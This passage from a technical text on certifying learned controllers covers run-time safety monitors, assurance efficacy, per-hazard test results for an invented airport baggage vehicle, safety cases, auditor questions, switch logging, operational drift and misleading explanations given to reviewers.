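Learned safety certificates, like the satellite's in an earlier section, also need monitoring. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that stops a robot arm when its measured movements contradict the certificate. The researchers set the monitor to raise the alarm early, because missing a robot's move into an unsafe state can have serious consequences. On another test system, which never left its safe region, every alarm came from a faulty certificate, and retraining the certificate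 removed them all.

Cima and colleagues treat the detector of unfamiliar input as part of the learned function. They would develop the network, the detector and the conventional software that tracks objects from image to image together to a high assurance level, and would not lower that level even if a separate safety monitor were present. They leave certification credit for run-time assurance to future work, partly because it is hard, as described earlier, to keep the monitor simpler than the network. If the monitor becomes too complex, they argue, developers would do better to improve the network itself.

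Their position is strict, but it fits the evidence on detectors. An applicant can still use a learned detector, as suggested earlier for learned switches, if its only role is to trigger the fallback sooner than the verified monitor would. The certifier need not credit the detector in the failure calculation, provided the fallback works wherever the detector might trigger it. In the Collins demonstration, a learned detector helps decide when the aircraft may resume after slowing down or halting. This use is riskier, but the conventional monitors can halt the aircraft again if the detector is wrong.

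### Assurance efficacy

Neogi and colleagues propose comparing such arrangements by "assurance efficacy", the amount by which a protective action reduces the risk from a particular hazard. This depends on the monitor and the switching logic as well as the action. Landing immediately may be an excellent response to a failing battery, but its efficacy is low if the monitor detects the problem too late.

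They warn against adding together the results for different hazards. Suppose that, in a million flights, an unprotected drone would leave its approved airspace and kill someone 10 times, and would damage itself 100 times. One strategy reduces the deaths to 1 and the damage to 90 cases, preventing 19 accidents in all. Another reduces the deaths only to 8 but the damage to 40 cases, preventing 62. The second strategy prevents more accidents in total but leaves eight times as many deaths.

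For this reason, assurance efficacy doesn't rank every pair of strategies. Two strategies can't be compared if they address different hazards, or if one makes an accident rarer and the other makes it less severe. Neogi and colleagues are also cautious about exact figures, because estimates for a new system may leave out rare events and unforeseen interactions. They have yet to define and validate measures that would indicate high or low efficacy.

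The measure covers needless interventions only to the extent that they create risk, so a monitor that landed the drone at every gust of wind might score well and still be useless for deliveries. An applicant who uses the measure should therefore also report the rate of needless interventions. Ancel et al. (2024) describe later NASA flight tests of a system that combined run-time assurance with real-time risk assessment and could start a protective action automatically or through the pilot.

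### Results for each risk category

Cima and colleagues warn that performance guarantees for learned components hold on average over all operating conditions, so a component with a good average can still perform badly in some conditions. The same is true of a monitor. Here are invented results for the baggage vehicle, sorted by hazard. The demands come from simulation and the needless interventions from 10,000 hours of normal driving.

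| Risk category | Demands | Missed interventions | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked aircraft ahead | 70,000 | 0 | 12 |
| Vehicle crossing | 25,000 | 0 | 150 |
| Edge of the paved area | 4,600 | 0 | 18 |
| Person on foot | 400 | 4 | 0 |
| All | 100,000 | 4 | 180 |

Overall, the monitor missed 1 demand in 25,000, which meets the target of 1 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence. But every missed intervention involved a pedestrian, and in that category the monitor missed 1 demand in 100. Most of the needless interventions involved crossing vehicles, so the search for their cause can start there.

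An applicant can rely on the overall rate to predict how many accidents will happen only while the mix of demands stays the same, with few involving people on foot. If the airport moves the vehicle to a terminal where half of the dangerous situations involve people on foot, the monitor will miss about 1 demand in 200, even though nobody has changed the software. The demands it misses, those involving people on foot, are also the most likely to kill someone.

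Reporting results separately for each category requires more tests. Showing a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 in each of the four categories takes about 120,000 demands without a failure, and 24 categories would take 720,000. At three minutes per demand, 100 simulators could run all 720,000 in 15 days. If testers can't create enough realistic cases for a category, the applicant can use a proof instead or keep the learned controller out of that category.

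The applicant and the certifier should agree on the categories before testing. If they divide the results in many ways afterwards, some categories will look bad by chance. The applicant could also hide a real weakness by merging categories. For example, combining people on foot with crossing vehicles would change the rate of missed demands from 1 in 100 to 1 in 6,350.

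## Presenting the switching logic for audit

After testing, the applicant gathers the rule, its proof, the code trace and the test results into a file that an auditor can check. The authority should already know the design by then, because discussions with the applicant start long before the evidence exists.

### Early meetings

In the United States, an applicant explains an unfamiliar design to the FAA in technical familiarisation meetings. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Exercising a Contextual Framework for Increasingly Autonomous Aviation Systems* (F3758-26, July 2026) helps applicants prepare for them. ASTM issued it because handovers between pilots and automatic systems become harder to explain as aircraft become more automated. The guide offers ways to analyse which tasks belong to the pilot and which to the aircraft, and whether each has enough authority for its responsibilities. For a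 drone with a learned controller, the resulting description could state who flies before and after the switch, whether the remote pilot can overrule the fallback, and who may give control back.

The guide doesn't recommend which tasks to automate. It assumes one pilot in charge of one aircraft, and leaves out the cyber security of onboard equipment and control links. It also states that its methods are not a means or method of compliance with any regulation, so an applicant who has followed F3758-26 has explained the system but still has to prove that it is safe. *A Safety Intent-Based Application of Part 23 "Pilot" and "Flightcrew" Requirements* (Cook, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the means of compliance, which gives the criteria that the design must meet, from the methods of compliance, which are the tests and analyses that show it meets them. For the baggage vehicle, the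 means might be a trigger threshold with a braking fallback, and the method might be a proof supported by brake tests.

EASA also recommends early, non-binding technical exchanges. It advises authorities to ask about the intended function, limits, human role, data, evidence and in-service monitoring before they discuss detailed approval routes. The applicant should bring draft risk categories to these meetings, since rewording a category takes little work until testers have sorted thousands of results by it.

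### A short safety case

The file needs a safety case to show how its contents fit together. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) cites the international standard ISO/IEC 15026, which calls an assurance argument "a reasoned, auditable artifact". Such an argument consists of claims, the evidence for them, and an explanation of why the evidence is enough.

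Suppose the top claim is that the baggage vehicle, travelling at up to 15 metres per second in its approved area, will stop before it hits a parked aircraft. The applicant could support it with five smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The rule triggers in every state that needs the fallback | Algebra comparing the rule with the exact stopping distance | The speedometer may read low |
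| Full braking stops the vehicle from all those states | Brake tests with a full load | The surface may be icy |
| The code runs the agreed rule | Trace from the sentence to the code, and a proof for the monitor | A programmer may have connected the wrong signal |
| The monitor receives valid readings in time | Sensor and timing tests | Low sun may mislead the learned controller and the monitor together |
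| Early braking creates no unacceptable danger | Counts of needless stops and their effects | A vehicle behind may fail to stop |

The argument is that the vehicle stops short of the aircraft if the rule triggers in time, the code follows the rule, the readings are valid and the brakes work. If any of these four claims is false, the argument fails. The fifth claim covers harm that the fallback itself might cause. If the authority has set an accident rate, the applicant also needs claims about how often the vehicle will need the fallback and how often the protection will fail.

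Safety engineers call the doubts in the last column "defeaters". *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends searching for them systematically and recording them in the case with their answers, much as engineers log hazards.

### A model entry for one risk category

Each risk category then gets its own entry. This example entry uses the 3.5-second rule from earlier sections, and XX marks the results and references that the applicant would fill in.

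| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Category | Parked aircraft ahead |
| Wording | If the aircraft is 3.5 seconds away or less at the present speed, or 3.5 metres away or less, the vehicle brakes fully |
| Rule in the monitor | *d* ≤ 3.5*v* or *d* ≤ 3.5 |
| Exact condition it must cover | *d* ≤ *vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*) + *e* |
| Source hazard | Collision with a parked aircraft, hazard log item XX |
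| Assumptions | Speed *v* at most 15 m/s and never under-read; delay *T* at most 0.5 s, including the wait for the next check; acceleration *a* at most 2 m/s²; braking *b* at least 3 m/s²; position error *e* at most 2 m |
| Missing data | Brake if either reading is absent or out of date |
| Fallback | Full braking |
| Return of control | When the aircraft is at least 10 metres beyond the trigger distance |
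| Test results | XX demands, XX missed interventions, XX needless interventions in XX hours |
| Code reference | Requirement XX, monitor version XX, handler XX |

The entry gives both conditions so that the auditor can compare them. At 15 metres per second, the monitor triggers at 52.5 metres and the exact condition requires 52.42 metres, a margin of only 8 centimetres. If the speedometer read 14.5 at that speed, the monitor would trigger at 50.75 metres, almost 1.7 metres too late. The words "never under-read" are therefore essential, and the auditor should ask for the sensor tests that support them.

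### The auditor's questions

An auditor can work through the file in the order the applicant built it, because a mistake about the hazards affects everything that follows.

| Question | Answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|
| 1. What should the system not be used for? | "There are no exclusions" |
| 2. Which hazards does no monitor check? | "None", without a separate hazard list to compare |
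| 3. At what speed and distance is the margin smallest? | Only an average margin |
| 4. Which assumption matters most if it is 10 per cent wrong? | "We added a safety factor" |
| 5. Is the fallback safe from every state in which the monitor can call it? | "We tested the usual situations" |
| 6. What could mislead the learned controller and the monitor together? | "They run on separate computers" |
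| 7. How can the switch itself go wrong? | "It might not trigger", and nothing else |
| 8. Where is this sentence in the code? | Different numbers in the document and the program |
| 9. Which risk category has the worst test results? | Only an overall rate |
| 10. What happens when you retrain the network? | "Nothing, because the monitor is separate" |

The auditor can use the fourth question to decide where to spend time. At 15 metres per second, the trigger would come 4.7 metres too late if the brakes were 10 per cent weaker than assumed, about 1.3 metres too late if the delay were 10 per cent longer, and only 12 centimetres too late if the position error were 10 per cent larger. The auditor should therefore read the brake tests first.

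Fenn and colleagues describe a standard set of prompts for finding software failures: omission, commission, early, late and value. For a switch, these mean that it never triggers, triggers without cause, triggers too soon, triggers too late or selects the wrong fallback. An applicant who has considered only omission has missed the failures that could make the fallback itself a hazard.

### What to record at each switch

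Brat and Pai recommend recording the monitor's data so that engineers can investigate incidents and notice early signs of trouble. Each switch record must contain enough data for someone to recalculate the decision later. Here is an invented entry for the baggage vehicle.

| Item | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Versions | Monitor 2.1, network 14, rule 3 |
| Check before the trigger | 12.0 m/s, 42.6 m, 3.55 s away |
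| Check at the trigger | 12.0 m/s, 41.4 m, 3.45 s away |
| Age and validity of readings | Both current and valid |
| Learned controller's command | Hold speed |
| Other monitors | None calling for action |
| Fallback selected | Full braking, available |
| Brakes took effect | 0.4 s after the trigger |
| Result | Stopped 7.8 m from the aircraft by the vehicle's own measurement |
| Return of control | Not permitted, aircraft still too close |

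The trigger is easy to explain. At 12 metres per second the limit is 42 metres, and the vehicle crossed it between two checks. The exact condition would have required braking at 36.4 metres, so the readable rule triggered 5 metres early, as designed.

The vehicle covered 4.8 metres before the brakes took effect and another 28.8 while stopping. The brakes therefore slowed it by only 2.5 metres per second squared, less than the minimum of 3 assumed in the model entry. With the weaker brakes, the 3.5-second rule is almost exactly sufficient at 12 metres per second, but at 15 it triggers about 8.5 metres too late. The vehicle stopped safely, but the operator should reduce its top speed until someone finds the cause.

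The same figure affects whether the intervention is judged necessary. Suppose a simulated replay without the monitor shows that the learned controller would have had the brakes working 30 metres from the aircraft. Using the assumed braking figure, an analyst would calculate that the vehicle would have stopped 6 metres short, and would wrongly conclude that the intervention was needless. Using the measured figure, the vehicle would have stopped only 1.2 metres short, which is less than the possible position error.

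A log of switches does not record a missed intervention, because no switch took place. The vehicle therefore also needs to continuously record its sensor readings and commands, and it can overwrite them after a set time if nothing has happened.

### Changes after approval

The approval can remain valid after an update to the learned controller if the monitor's assumptions still hold and the updated controller does not trigger the fallback more often, or in more difficult situations, than the certifier has accepted.

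| Change to the baggage vehicle | Effect on the approval |
|---|---|
| Retrained network with the same command limits and no more need for the fallback | Stands, once the applicant has repeated the tests that show this |
| Retrained network that tends to brake later | The trigger distance is still correct, but more frequent use of the fallback may raise the accident rate |
| Network allowed to accelerate at 3 m/s² instead of 2 | The trigger is 2.75 m too late at 15 m/s, so the rule must change |
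| Larger network on a shared processor | The monitor may run late, so the applicant must repeat the timing tests |
| Same software at a terminal with more people on foot | The mix of dangerous situations changes, so the old overall failure rate no longer applies |
| New sensor, threshold or fallback | The applicant must redo the affected proofs and tests |

Suppose the certifier has accepted a rate of one dangerous situation per 1,000 hours. To claim this rate for a retrained network with 95 per cent confidence, the applicant needs about 3,000 representative hours without a dangerous situation.

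Some monitors contain knowledge about a particular network. Fenn and colleagues note that developers may identify where a network performs badly while developing it, with less rigour than the monitor requires. NASA's taxiing system, for example, used its network only at certain hours because afternoon shadows caused errors. A retrained network might fail at other times of day, and the old limits would then give false assurance even though the monitor's code had not changed.

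Operators can also change a system gradually without anyone calling it an update. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, call this "practical drift" and illustrate it with an aircraft that taxis using a neural network. In 24 of 32 flight tests, the protection disengaged the network when it should have, a success rate of 75 per cent. They then suppose that the operator, wanting to clear the runway faster, lets the aircraft stray further before disengaging. Measured against the original requirement, the protection now fails in 4 of 10 taxi operations, and the combined estimate falls to

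(24 + 6) ÷ (32 + 10) = 71 per cent.

They also raise their estimate of how often the runway markings are obscured from 5 to 6.7 per cent. This increases the calculated probability of leaving the side of the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, a risk ratio of 1.49, but the official risk category is still "low". If the operator also delays emergency braking, the probability reaches about 24 in 100,000, or 15 times the approved level. This breaks the safety target, even if no aircraft has yet left the runway.

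The numbers are illustrative and ten operations are very few, but they show how a readable category can hide a rise of almost half in the underlying risk. Operators should therefore report the ratio of the risk to its approved level alongside the category. They must also keep counting failures against the approved requirement, because counting against the relaxed one would make late disengagements look like successes.

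### Safety cases that change in operation

A fixed safety case can go out of date as conditions change. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) reviews several proposals for safety cases that are updated while the system runs, often called dynamic assurance cases. In an early proposal, *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017), an underwater vehicle completes its safety argument only after choosing a new configuration and checking that configuration against its requirements. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) reports work with industry that applied assurance measures to an aviation platform using a neural network, to inform the safety observers on board.

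Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, calculate risk from a bow-tie diagram, which connects threats to accidents through the barriers between them. In their simulated car, the threats are pedestrians and other vehicles in its path. The learned controller is the first barrier and a conventional emergency brake is the second. For each threat,

collision rate = threat rate × chance that the controller fails × chance that the brake fails.

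The probabilities used to calculate risk depend on the conditions. Blurred or blocked cameras make the controller more likely to fail, and heavy rain makes the radar-based brake less reliable. If the calculated risk exceeds a set limit, ReSonAte can mark the corresponding claim in the safety case as no longer valid, and the car can stop. The probabilities come from earlier simulations, and *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes storing them in lookup tables, which an auditor could inspect.

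In 608 simulated runs, ReSonAte's changing estimate fitted the observed collisions better than a single fixed rate, even though Hartsell and colleagues had calculated the fixed rate from those same collisions. ReSonAte overestimated the risk, a cautious error, when it predicted more than one collision per minute. The calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs lengthened each processing cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. In one underwater example, the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 25 per cent when a thruster weakened and fell to 15 per cent after the vehicle redistributed the work.

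The formula assumes that the barriers fail independently, so it could understate the risk in a storm that blinds both the cameras and the radar, unless the lookup tables capture the storm's effect on both.

Herd and Heinemann update confidence in a claim instead of an accident rate. For every ten camera frames, their system counts *r* frames that meet a safety limit and *s* that break it, and calculates

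belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

Ten good frames give a belief of 0.83. Seven good frames and three bad ones give a belief of 0.58 and a disbelief of 0.25. The system combines these values with its earlier confidence in the claim, then applies an immediate penalty for any violations. The penalty matters because the traffic cone detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106 in earlier tests. Adding three failures in ten to those totals would lower the success rate only from 95.7 to 95.6 per cent, too small a change to notice.

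In simulation, confidence dropped when the detector missed cones, then recovered slowly. But the simulator had the true position of every cone, which is not available to a car on the road. Herd and Heinemann also assume that successive groups of frames are independent, which is doubtful for video. They suggest that auditors may prefer periodic summaries and a record of how the operator handled each violation over a live stream of figures.

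A certifier could reasonably let such a system restrict operation on its own when confidence falls, but should not let it relax a trigger threshold when confidence rises. Fenn and colleagues object to the similar idea of reducing safety margins when the current situation seems low-risk, because aviation's fail-safe principles require margins for unforeseen conditions.

### Clear explanations of bad systems

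A well-written file can also persuade an auditor to accept something false. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a program for bail decisions that used race and gender, which experts considered unacceptable. They generated a clear list of if-then rules that closely matched the program's decisions but mentioned neither. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times as likely to trust the program after seeing this list as after seeing its actual rules.

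Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that an explanation can match every decision and still mislead, because it may name a quantity that is only correlated with the one the system uses. Suppose all the slow test runs of a vehicle took place at night. A monitor that responded to darkness could match the statement "the vehicle triggers later at low speed" in every test, then stop matching it on the first slow run in daylight. The applicant should therefore show both that the code uses the quantities named in the explanation and that its decisions match the explanation on the test data.

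Other studies suggest that people give explanations too much credit. The review *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants treated the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the explanation formats they liked and trusted least. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants switched to an AI's answer in 48 per cent of cases when it was right and 34 per cent when it was wrong. They could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but 34 per cent is a high rate for accepting errors.

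None of these participants was certifying a machine, but safety reviewers face similar pressures. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), reviewers may have to search a poorly organised safety case for its argument, and may end up checking presentation instead of content. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) lists arguments about small drones that sound convincing but prove little, such as the claim that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights had no problems. Even if those flights were representative, they would rule out only failure rates above about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

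The applicant is also under pressure to believe the safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes building a safety case as motivated reasoning, since the developers are trying to reach a favourable conclusion, and recommends searching systematically for defeaters to counter this. *Assurance 2.0* adds the "countercase", a full argument that the system is unsafe. It also points out that outside reviewers usually arrive towards the end, when changes are expensive.

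Training in logic may not be enough to protect reviewers from a bias towards approval. Siu and colleagues reanalysed another team's results from students and researchers who knew temporal logic, and found signs of the same bias they had seen in their own participants. They suggest studying whether penalties for wrong approvals would help.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends making people answer a question such as "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?" before they can accept it. Before reading the applicant's evidence, an auditor could similarly write down one way each risk category might fail. The certifier could also test the review by planting ten errors in a copy of the file, such as a reversed inequality or a speed in the wrong units. If the reviewers find only six, they have probably missed some of the applicant's mistakes too.
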